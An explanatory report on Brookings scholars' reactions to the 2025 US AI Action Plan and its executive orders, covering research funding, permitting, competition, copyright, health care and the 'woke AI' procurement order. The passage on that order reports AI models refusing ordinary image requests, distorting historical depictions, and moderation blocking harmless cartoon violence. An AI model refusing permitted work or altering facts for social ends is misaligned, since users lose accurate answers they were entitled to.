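# Brookings scholars' reactions to America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

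## What the White House published on 23 July 2025, and who answered at Brookings

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a 28-page policy document on how the federal government should help Americans develop, use and export artificial intelligence (AI). The same day, President Donald Trump signed three executive orders on AI, covering political bias in the systems that the government buys, permits for data centers, and exports. Eight days later, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a collection of short responses by 15 authors, many of whom liked the plan's aims but doubted its means.

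An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, though it is not a statute and cannot by itself cancel state law. The plan binds nobody, and the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI-governance professionals, noted this difference in its account of the release. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) concluded on the day the plan was published that its value would depend on later orders and on what the agencies did with it.

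### Where the plan came from

Trump commissioned the plan in the first week of his second term. His order of 23 January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He gave his advisers on science and technology, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days to submit a plan to achieve this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which he had revoked, and to identify anything that hindered the new policy. The order's opening section said American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which later became a point of dispute. The plan came out on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

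The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), OSTP published a request for public comments on 6 February. It asked universities, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments for their priorities, and closed the request on 15 March. It received more than 10,000 comments, on subjects from chip manufacturing to worker training, and the White House (2025) published them all online in April. It is hard to tell how far the comments shaped the plan, because the drafters did not trace individual recommendations back to them. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a January 2026 hearing, describes the plan as incorporating the public's feedback.

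### What the plan recommends

The White House hosts the full document, and the government's AI website has a summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, which sorts the contents into three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" has 15 of the 30 headings, "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, and "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven. Under each heading is a short diagnosis and then a list of recommended actions, usually with an agency to lead them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policies, gives no budget or completion date for any action.

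That matters most for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much university research. The AI Action Plan calls for NSF to turn the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program begun in 2024 that gives researchers and teachers access to computing power and data, into a lasting operation. With the Energy Department and others, NSF would also invest in automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely and build secure computing environments for work on restricted federal data. It would join a military-led research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and make AI skills a priority in its education funding.

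Some funding followed the plan. The House Science Committee reported that by January 2026, NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories and had committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, to open AI models for science. But the American Institute of Physics noted that the administration's budget request for NSF would add AI funding in many research directorates while cutting their overall budgets by 40% to 75%.

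The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. America's AI Action Plan calls for NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST would also bring companies, academics and public bodies together on national AI standards for fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in those fields. It would also give other federal agencies guidelines for testing their own AI systems.

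The plan would give much of the testing work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit inside NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. CAISI would lead the evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Part of the reasoning is that American models are ahead, so the dangers found in them are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. CAISI would also examine foreign systems for hidden backdoors, and agencies would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

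Bullock listed this part of the plan first among the things he welcomed. It describes a cooperative program, though, with no licensing. CAISI would work "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan does not propose requiring companies to submit a model, wait for the results before releasing it, or act on them. Lutnick had likewise told CAISI to set up voluntary agreements with companies.

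In its section on adoption, America's AI Action Plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry, the phrase that drew the most attention from health-care specialists at Brookings. The plan argues that the bottleneck for AI is now its slow uptake, especially in large, established organizations, and singles out health care as a slow sector. Among the causes it lists distrust, complicated regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", and so acknowledges that some of the caution has a reason. To speed up adoption, it recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and researchers could quickly deploy and test AI tools under the supervision of a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration if they share data and results openly.

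In a separate section on evaluation, America's AI Action Plan proposes that the Energy Department and NSF fund AI testbeds, which are secure, real-world settings for piloting new systems before they reach the market. Its examples are farming, transport and health care delivery. The plan also calls for CAISI to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods. It suggests that, over time, regulators should explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

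America's AI Action Plan supports open-source and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, more than many readers might expect from a document so concerned with China. It says that start-ups can build on these models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send outside, and that academics need access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) for rigorous experiments. It also sees strategic value in open models because they could become global standards. Developers would still decide whether to release their models openly. The government would help indirectly by making computing power easier to get, including through a spot and forward market like those for commodities, and by campaigning for small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

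America's AI Action Plan covers worker training in two pillars. The innovation pillar predicts disruption across "all industries and occupations" and calls for the Labor Department to use existing funds for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI. A new AI Workforce Research Hub would study the effects on employment and plan for several scenarios, and the Treasury would clarify that employers can often reimburse AI training tax-free. In response to concern about a shortage of electricians and heating and cooling technicians to build and run data centers, the infrastructure pillar proposes apprenticeships, courses that employers help design, and early exposure to these jobs for middle and high school students.

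### The permitting order

The infrastructure pillar is also the part of the plan most directly tied to a binding instruction, Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for AI work. It also covers what those centers depend on: power lines, gas pipelines, generating equipment, semiconductors, networking gear and data storage, along with the factories that make them. For generation, the order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources", but not wind or solar.

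A project qualifies for special treatment if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

A data center large enough to fall under the order has already passed the megawatt test, so the $500 million threshold matters for suppliers, such as a turbine factory or a pipeline. The order sets no criteria for using the power to designate, which makes both thresholds less strict than they look. The House Science Committee mentions only the two numerical thresholds in its summary.

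The Commerce Secretary must launch a program of financial support for these projects. It could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project will produce). The order doesn't specify an amount, and any spending depends on what Congress appropriates.

Most of the text concerns environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), agencies must study the effects of major federal actions before taking them. They can skip the detailed study for a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally has no significant effect on the environment. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that could help qualifying projects, and told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate work on new ones.

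A less conspicuous clause requires agencies to presume that aid worth less than half of a project's total cost does not give the government substantial control over the project. Aid without such control does not count as a major federal action, so a $2 billion data center could ordinarily receive $900 million in federal loans without the loans themselves triggering a NEPA review. A lease of federal land, for example, might still trigger one.

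Other provisions shorten other queues:

- The federal permitting council may put qualifying projects on a public dashboard with schedules for expedited review, and must speed their way into FAST-41, a coordinated permitting process that Congress created in 2015.
- The Environmental Protection Agency must help by writing or changing rules under the main air, water, toxic-substance and contaminated-site laws, and must identify polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse.
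- On federal sites chosen for data centers, officials will consult about endangered species once for ten years of common construction activities, at the level of the whole program.
- The Army has 180 days to decide whether such projects need their own nationwide permit for work in protected waters.

The order also opens public land. After consulting industry, the Interior and Energy Departments must offer authorizations for sites they identify, and the Defense Department may lease land on military bases through a competitive process. The law firm Pillsbury (2025) saw these provisions and a parallel Energy Department announcement as a coordinated push that built on the department's April request for industry's views on using its land.

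The order closely follows the plan's proposals on exclusions, FAST-41, water permits and federal land. Its financial support and its rule on federal aid go beyond the plan's permitting section. The order omits one of that section's recommendations, which is to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecommunications infrastructure behind AI. It directs only federal agencies, so it does not change state and local approvals.

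In one of the other two orders, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In the other, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Commerce Department to invite industry groups to propose packages of American chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for sale abroad with federal support.

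### Brookings and its roundup

Brookings is a research organization whose scholars write on public policy under their own names. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) collects 14 responses to the plan, each a few paragraphs long, after a short neutral introduction. They are arranged alphabetically by author surname. Two of the pieces have two authors, and Nicol Turner Lee wrote one alone and another with Judy Wang, so there are 15 contributors in all.

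| Author | Subject of the contribution |
|---|---|
| Sorelle Friedler | Government influence over what AI systems generate |
| Cameron F. Kerry | Exports and "sovereign AI", countries' efforts to keep control over the AI they depend on |
| Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier | AI in credit scoring and mortgage lending |
| Raj Korpan | The condition of NSF |
| Ivan Lopez | Evaluation of AI in clinical care |
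| Mark Muro | How ready US regions are for AI |
| Chinasa T. Okolo | Graduate training and research talent |
| Stephanie K. Pell | Security work and staffing in federal agencies |
| Landry Signé | "Agile governance": rules that regulators keep revising with those affected |
| Nicol Turner Lee | Bias, data and the idea of objective AI |
| Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee | Copyright in AI training |
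| Darrell M. West | Universities and federal research support |
| Tom Wheeler | Competition among AI companies |
| Niam Yaraghi | Health information technology |

Korpan, Okolo and West all write about research funding and talent, and Lopez and Yaraghi both write about health care. None of the scholars focuses on the permitting order, although Muro touches on permits and environmental rules. None focuses on dangerous capabilities in frontier models either, although Pell comes closest by asking whether agencies have the people to evaluate them.

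The authors sign no joint statement and make no common recommendations. Brookings states at the foot of the page that each publication represents "the sole views of its author(s)", so it would be inaccurate to attribute their views to Brookings. Some contributors praise a feature of the plan that others attack.

*Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a separate article Brookings published the same day, discloses that Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM are "general, unrestricted donors" to the institution. It also says that the findings are solely the authors' and that no donation influenced them. Unrestricted gifts are not tied to a particular study, which lowers the risk of direct influence, but the assurance still comes from Brookings itself. The scholars' responses to the plan offer some evidence for it, since some take positions that would not suit a large AI developer. Wheeler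 warns against enriching a few dominant technology firms, and Wang and Turner Lee side with artists and authors against companies that train AI on their work without paying.

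## The first week: praise for the aims, doubts about agencies, oversight and safety

Niam Yaraghi, who wrote about health information technology, gave the warmest response in the Brookings roundup. He wrote that the plan "gets many things right", and singled out its support for open-source models, regulatory sandboxes and secure access to government data. He thought these could speed up drug discovery, diagnosis and personalized treatment. Landry Signé liked the leading role for private companies, the cuts to red tape and the attention to training workers. Darrell M. West called the expansion of data centers, investment in AI, exports and the use of algorithms across government "noble objectives".

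Mark Muro was less enthusiastic. He compared the plan with a framework Brookings uses to judge American cities' readiness for AI by their talent, innovation infrastructure and business adoption. He concluded that the plan "could be moderately helpful" to regions if the government implemented it thoughtfully and funded it.

Opinion outside the roundup was similar. Frazier (2025) wrote *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* five days after the release for Lawfare, a site published in cooperation with Brookings. He noted that many observers were calling the plan "not bad", and he too expected its scope to make it hard to carry out.

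### Weakened agencies

Four contributors argued that the administration was weakening the institutions it needed to carry out the plan. Raj Korpan, the sharpest critic among them, wrote that the plan gave NSF a long list of jobs while the administration was "gutting the very agency it relies on". He cited more than 1,600 canceled grants, dismissed staff, and billions of dollars that he said the administration was illegally refusing to spend. He also alleged that a covert political review was replacing peer review.

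His number for the cancelled grants is sound. Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026) reports about 1,600 cancelled grants, worth more than $1 billion. The Guardian (2025), using figures from the tracking group Grant Witness, reported nearly 2,000 cancellations by September 2025 and said NSF had reversed 420 of them.

The legal claims are less settled. Several educational and labor groups sued NSF in June 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*, the disputed grants were for projects to bring more women and underrepresented groups into science, so it is unclear how many paid for the "foundational AI" that Korpan mentioned. In September 2025, Judge Jia Cobb declined to order NSF to stop the cancellations while the case went on. She thought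 the claims over past cancellations probably belonged in another court, and that the groups had not shown they were likely to win their constitutional claims. In March 2026, however, she let them pursue the claim that NSF had broken the law on agency procedure when it changed its priorities.

Congress had protected NSF's budget on paper. The administration had asked for a 57% cut for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, although the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* notes that the same request made AI a priority. Congress cut the budget by about 4%, to $8.75 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*.

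Much of that money did not reach researchers. Quinn reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) that NSF had made 6,200 grants in the fiscal year by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), found that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget.

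Where the withheld money was going matters for Korpan's argument. Wen (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese-language summary of an August report in *Nature*, describes $1 billion that NSF had placed in a central account, out of reach of its ordinary programs. An anonymous NSF employee said that most of it was for a program on "major research challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Wen also reports that NSF used to spread payments for many grants over several years. It now mostly pays the full amount at the start and is also paying off older grants, so the same total funds fewer new ones.

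AI has probably suffered less than other subjects. NSF's division for the social and behavioral sciences had made only 84 new grants, about 11% of its usual number, mostly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, economics and political science got none. Zhang (2026) reports in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that astronomy grants fell by half, mathematics by more than 30% and physics by about 13%. Korpan's headline, that cuts to NSF would undermine the AI strategy "before it starts", therefore looks too strong. His broader point, that NSF is valuable for long-term work across disciplines that private companies would not do, has held up better, because many of the disciplines he had in mind lost the most.

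NSF's leaders see the changes as an improvement. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), a letter to scientists, acting head Brian Stone promised to keep judging proposals on merit, manage grants more deliberately as a portfolio, and use AI to speed up discovery. But the administration again requested a cut of more than half for fiscal 2027, to $4 billion. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF would plan for 2,900 competitive awards on that budget, compared with 7,400 in fiscal 2025.

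Chinasa T. Okolo, who had recently finished a doctorate in computer science, worried about the supply of researchers. She wanted new AI fellowships and internships at technology companies. She also wanted the NSF to expand its AI research institutes and CSGrad4US, a program that helps Americans in industry jobs return to university for a doctorate in computing. The plan includes little of this. Its closest proposal is for the Energy Department to expand research training for students, including graduate students, at its national laboratories.

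NSF's graduate research fellowships, one of its main fellowship programs, did better than she might have expected. The administration requested enough money for around 800 in fiscal 2026, but AIP found that NSF had awarded nearly 2,600 by April. The fellowships cover many sciences, not only computing. By the end of the summer, neither chamber of Congress had specified an amount for them for the next year.

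West thought the biggest problem was what the administration was doing outside the plan. Universities had lost grants, foreign students faced new obstacles, and the government was punishing academics for their politics. Muro called the lack of any way to attract more foreign students and scholars "a huge gap". The plan does have pages on training Americans but nothing on visas, an omission that Just Security, an online forum on law and security, called critical. Muro also noted that the two sections on AI science and AI-enabled science never use the word "universities", although one of them gives "research institutions" a part in building automated laboratories.

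Some later evidence fits West's complaint about universities. In April 2026 NSF restricted new grants to a group of elite universities, according to Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*. NSF lifted the hold on Duke, Harvard and Yale in late May. Its reasons were unclear, so the episode does not prove that it was punishing the universities for political reasons.

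Stephanie K. Pell questioned whether the government had enough staff to carry out the plan. Agencies such as NIST and the Department of Homeland Security would have to test frontier models, share information on threats and publish guidance on weaknesses in AI systems. After the administration's purge of federal workers, Pell wrote, it was "unclear whether federal agencies can rise to the occasion". Speakers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, had raised the same doubt on 29 July. The moderator's account, Bailey's *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), lists limited technical talent in government and inadequate funding among the main risks.

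The staffing figures support her doubts. By the month the plan came out, NSF had already lost a third of its staff, according to Government Executive's *NSF slashes most career executive roles after shedding one-third of staff* (2025). By February 2026 NIST had shrunk by 17%, compared with about 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce, according to Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026). More than 700 people left NIST in 2025. A hiring freeze was in force, and new employees made up no more than 2% of the workforce at any science agency. In February 2026 NSF was seeking approval to hire again, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026).

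NIST's budget rose in 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee advertised a 21% increase, but most of that was money legislators had earmarked for outside projects. Without the earmarks, AIP put the increase at 2.3%. Pell's question remains open because none of these figures is specific to CAISI, the unit within NIST that would test frontier models, and a small team can gain good people while the institute around it shrinks.

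### Oversight, competition and copyright

Signé praised the private sector but thought the plan neglected many issues, including privacy, biased algorithms, surveillance and unchecked corporate control over critical technologies. He saw two underlying problems. The pacing problem is that technology changes much faster than law. The coordination problem is that adoption slows and the public loses trust when agencies respond separately. He proposed addressing both through agile governance, which would rely on data about results and on supervised trials.

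The plan already contains some of his tools, including sandboxes and regular meetings of agencies and researchers, which CAISI would hold. But its proposed changes to existing rules would mostly loosen them. It recommends that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and that agencies revise or repeal rules that do so unnecessarily. It proposes no similar inquiry into harms that existing rules miss. Agile governance would need both inquiries, since a regulator that learns from experience will sometimes have to add a rule.

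Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also wanted flexible oversight, but his main subject was competition. He agreed with the plan's opening claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, but thought the plan would fail to produce that ecosystem because of the "absence of a domestic competition policy". He argued that if the government only loosens the rules, the few dominant companies would get richer and discourage newcomers. New applications would then arrive more slowly, and foreign companies would take market share.

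This is only partly fair to the plan, which includes measures for competition even if it does not label them so. AGORA's copy of the plan states that anyone who needs a lot of computing power must often sign a long contract with a giant cloud company, at a price "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups". The plan's proposed market in computing power, with shorter commitments, would lower that barrier. Its support for open models would also help newcomers by sparing them the cost of training their own.

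They would help companies enter the market but do little about how dominant companies behave once a rival appears. The plan makes no recommendations on mergers, exclusive deals or companies that favor their own products. It does recommend reviewing the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, began under Biden, and changing or dropping past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Wheeler's criticism is strongest on this point. The advocacy group Public Knowledge made a similar criticism in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, but credited the plan for its work on evaluation and interpretability.

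In "Trump's AI plan quietly guts copyright protections", Judy Wang and Nicol Turner Lee concluded that AI companies could now stop worrying about political backlash or lawsuits over copyright, and that small creators who cannot afford to sue would suffer most. AI companies train their models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and artists and publishers want to be paid. The companies usually rely on fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Wang and Turner Lee acknowledged that the plan does not mention the issue. They inferred the administration's position from Trump's speech at the launch, in which he said that paying for every piece of training data was "not doable" and that China was not doing it.

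The speech is good evidence of what the president wants, but it doesn't show that anyone has gutted copyright. Neither a speech nor a policy document that omits the subject can change the Copyright Act. Private owners bring most copyright suits and judges decide what counts as fair use, so the president's sympathy doesn't remove the companies' legal risk. The omission could even count against the companies. According to Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, a copyright exemption for training was the main thing they asked for and did not get. Still, Wang and Turner Lee were right to notice that the drafters had AI companies' interests in mind. The only intellectual property in the plan's recommendations belongs to those companies, and the government would help protect it from theft.

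### Environmental rules and workers

Muro credited the plan with tackling energy, permits and data centers "aggressively", but objected that it treats environmental regulations as "mere impediments to U.S. domination" when they are also a way to manage difficult trade-offs. The text mostly supports his criticism. The plan says that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build quickly enough, and it proposes "streamlining or reducing" regulations under the main air and water laws. It also suggests a nationwide permit for work in protected waters that would not require developers to notify the government before building. However, it limits the new exemptions from detailed review to actions that normally have no significant environmental effect, and it calls for AI tools to improve reviews as well as speed them up. It does not discuss how a data center might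 harm its neighbors through its effects on water, air quality or noise.

His objection was to the plan as a whole, and he did not discuss the terms of the permitting order, such as its spending threshold or its rule on federal loans. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at AEI, treated data centers, chip factories and power grids as strategic assets, and Bailey's summary endorses faster permitting without raising Muro's concern.

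Muro also thought the plan ignored support for workers and the growth of regional technology clusters. He was right about the clusters but overstated the lack of support for workers. The plan has several proposals for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI, including pilot projects run by states.

At the AEI event, Molly Kinder, a Brookings senior fellow who studies generative AI and work, addressed whether retraining is enough. In Bailey's paraphrase, she warned of a labor shock in which the automation of mental work would produce winners and losers. Jobs held mostly by women would be among those disrupted, and schools and training programs would not be able to keep up. The panelists called for a redesigned safety net and new ways to help people move between jobs, beyond the usual skills training. The plan offers retraining and research on AI's effects on work, but no new income support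 for people whose occupations shrink. Two days later, Signé called the workforce program "commendable" but did not discuss what would happen to people for whom retraining fails.

### Health care, and what "safety" meant

The clearest disagreement in the roundup is over medicine. Ivan Lopez rejected a "try-first" culture in health care. He wrote that clinicians and researchers were asking for a slower pace, and that the evidence behind many AI tools was poor. He cited a systematic review in which only 5% of studies of large language models had used data from real patient care. Researchers also tend to report measures that are a weak guide to whether a tool helps patients. He concluded that until rigorous evaluation is normal, fast-tracking AI into clinics "will cause more harm than good".

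Yaraghi expected large gains. By 2030, he wrote, AI systems could share records securely, advise clinicians during care and take over some of their paperwork. But he said these gains depended on adding three things the plan does not mention. He wanted it to build on FHIR, a technical standard for exchanging health records, to match the patient-privacy protections in HIPAA, the federal health-information law, and to keep clinicians in charge of decisions.

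Both men wanted safeguards but differed over which should come first. Lopez wanted hospitals to test a tool on their own patients before relying on it, because a model that works well on one set of data can fail elsewhere. He called for prospective studies, which follow a tool's performance as new cases arrive, and for help so that poorer hospitals could run them. Yaraghi was readier to start using the tools within sandboxes, with a clinician checking the results.

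The 5% figure supports Lopez's case for caution, but it does not establish his conclusion about harm. It describes how researchers had tested language models, and a badly tested tool may be useful, useless or dangerous. Comparing harm with benefit would also require knowing how often clinicians make mistakes without AI. Lopez was also a little hard on the plan's testbeds. He objected that shared datasets rarely reflect a particular hospital's patients, but the plan describes testbeds as "secure, real-world settings", which is closer to the trials he wanted. His objection still applies to a hospital whose patients differ from those at the test site. He welcomed the plan's work on the science of evaluation, and said its success would depend on whether people in health care acted on the results.

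For Lopez, safety meant preventing wrong triage decisions, biased predictions and other harm to patients. Signé was concerned about consumers and citizens who might lose their privacy or be treated unfairly by an algorithm. Korpan wanted public research to make AI reliable for all communities. Pell asked whether the government would have enough capable people to find dangers at all, and she was the only one to discuss testing frontier models for national-security risks. Signé listed national security among his concerns but did not elaborate.

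Nobody in the roundup wrote about loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. Each contributor had only a few paragraphs, so the omission does not show that they thought the risk unimportant. But the plan comes closer to the subject. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that this makes their behavior hard to predict. It also proposes a military-led research program on interpretability and "AI control systems", mainly so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could rely on AI when lives are at stake.

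The AEI panel spent more time on frontier systems. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued for frequent, independent evaluations of their safety and security, similar to financial audits. Bailey credits the plan with championing this model, but under the plan CAISI would test the systems in partnership with their developers, and no outside auditor is required. The panel also criticized the plan for barely addressing children who use chatbots and AI companions, a subject none of the Brookings contributors had raised.

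## The dispute over the "woke AI" order

The plan's demand for AI "free from top-down ideological bias" drew the strongest objections of principle from Brookings scholars. Trump made that demand binding in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The critics doubted that officials should judge a model's politics, or that anyone could build a model without a point of view.

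### What the order requires

In the order, the administration argued that Americans will increasingly learn and find information through AI, and that they will get worse answers if developers build "ideological biases or social agendas" into their models. Trump singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gave three examples without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

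The first example matches a well-known episode from 2024, when Google apologized for its Gemini image generator and said it had overcorrected for diversity, according to an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The episode gives the administration a reasonable case, because a developer had made a product less accurate by adjusting it for social ends. An agency buying such a product for its staff would want to know about the adjustment.

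The order tells agency heads to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

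The second principle ends with an exception that, on a plain reading, would let a company sell the government a model with a political slant as long as it disclosed the slant. A vendor can meet its duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's evaluations or its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers.

The order covers only what federal agencies buy, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. He gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance that had to allow for technical limitations, leave vendors some latitude, avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable, and make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. The guidance also had to help agencies decide whether to apply the principles to models they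 build themselves and to other kinds of AI. The order's best example, an image generator, is arguably one of those other kinds, for which the principles are optional.

After the guidance came out, agencies had to write the principles into each new contract for a language model. If a vendor breaks those terms, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time and loses the contract, it must also pay for removing its system.

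The plan, not the order, instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework. R Street, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework, so it is unclear what the drafters wanted to remove. Nicol Turner Lee predicted that NIST's work against bias would end and that the Federal Trade Commission would lose some of its jurisdiction. Both predictions go further than the plan, which proposes to edit the framework and review the commission's past investigations and orders.

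### Who decides what a model may say

In the Brookings roundup, Sorelle Friedler wrote that decisions about what AI systems may generate "are not for the government to make", whether it prohibits content or requires it. Every AI company already makes these decisions through its training data and through automated filters that check the output. Companies block child sexual abuse material, hateful speech and sometimes political or religious content, for reasons of law, social norms and business. Friedler did not think they always did this well. She and her colleagues had found that OpenAI's moderation system was likely to block even PG-rated violence by animated superheroes.

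That principle is too broad to apply to government purchases. An agency that buys a chatbot for its own staff has to decide what it wants the chatbot to do, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else. Friedler's worry is stronger if a company sells the same model to everybody, because a change made to please the government would then reach the public too.

Another Brookings article, *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, goes further, calling the policy "top-down censorship" and comparing it to China's requirement that AI follow Communist Party ideology. The comparison leaves out that the order covers only federal purchasing, so an American company can still offer the public a model that no agency would buy.

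The article is more persuasive on vagueness. It asks what "ideological bias" means and whether a model that criticized Trump would fail the test. Its example is Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, who wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the ranking as a failure to respect "objective historical facts", although any such ranking depends on judgment. As a state official, he was not applying the order, but a federal official could read "objectivity" the same way.

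The article also calls the standards "unwritten", which is wrong, because section 3 of the order sets them out. Its description of them as "largely undefined" is fair. The order defines only "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system", not "ideological dogma", "partisan" or "objectivity". Its description of DEI groups the distortion of facts about race or sex, which few buyers would want, with the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official could therefore count an accurate explanation of systemic racism as either truth-seeking or dogma.

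OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". The memo clarifies what vendors must hand over. Agencies must request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, risks and test results
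- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. But the memo doesn't set a passing score or define neutrality, so vendors know which documents to file but have to guess how an official will judge an answer.

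OMB also exempted national security systems, though it encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. It did not require agencies to apply the rules to models released under free open-source licenses, and it excluded AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### The First Amendment

According to the Brookings article, the policy violates the First Amendment. R Street also disliked the order, and warned that letting officials define ideological bias "could set a dangerous precedent", since each new administration could target different speech. But it thought a First Amendment conflict was unlikely, because neither the plan nor the order directly regulates how companies make or use models.

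The government has wide freedom as a buyer, though the Supreme Court has set limits. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), it held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking on public matters. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV. The Court distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program.

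By that distinction, a rule for the chatbot that an agency's staff will use looks like an ordinary product specification, while a rule for the model that the same company offers to the public would be much harder to defend. The order can be read either way, because it refers to how developers build a model as well as to the version they deliver. DEI is also the only dogma the order names, which gives a challenger some evidence that the government is favoring one side.

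The vagueness argument is weaker as a legal argument than as a policy argument. The article cites a warning by Justice Antonin Scalia in a 2015 decision, apparently *Johnson v. United States*, which struck down part of a criminal sentencing law. Vague criminal laws can put people in prison, but the Court was more tolerant of imprecise standards when the government acts as a patron in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), a case about arts grants.

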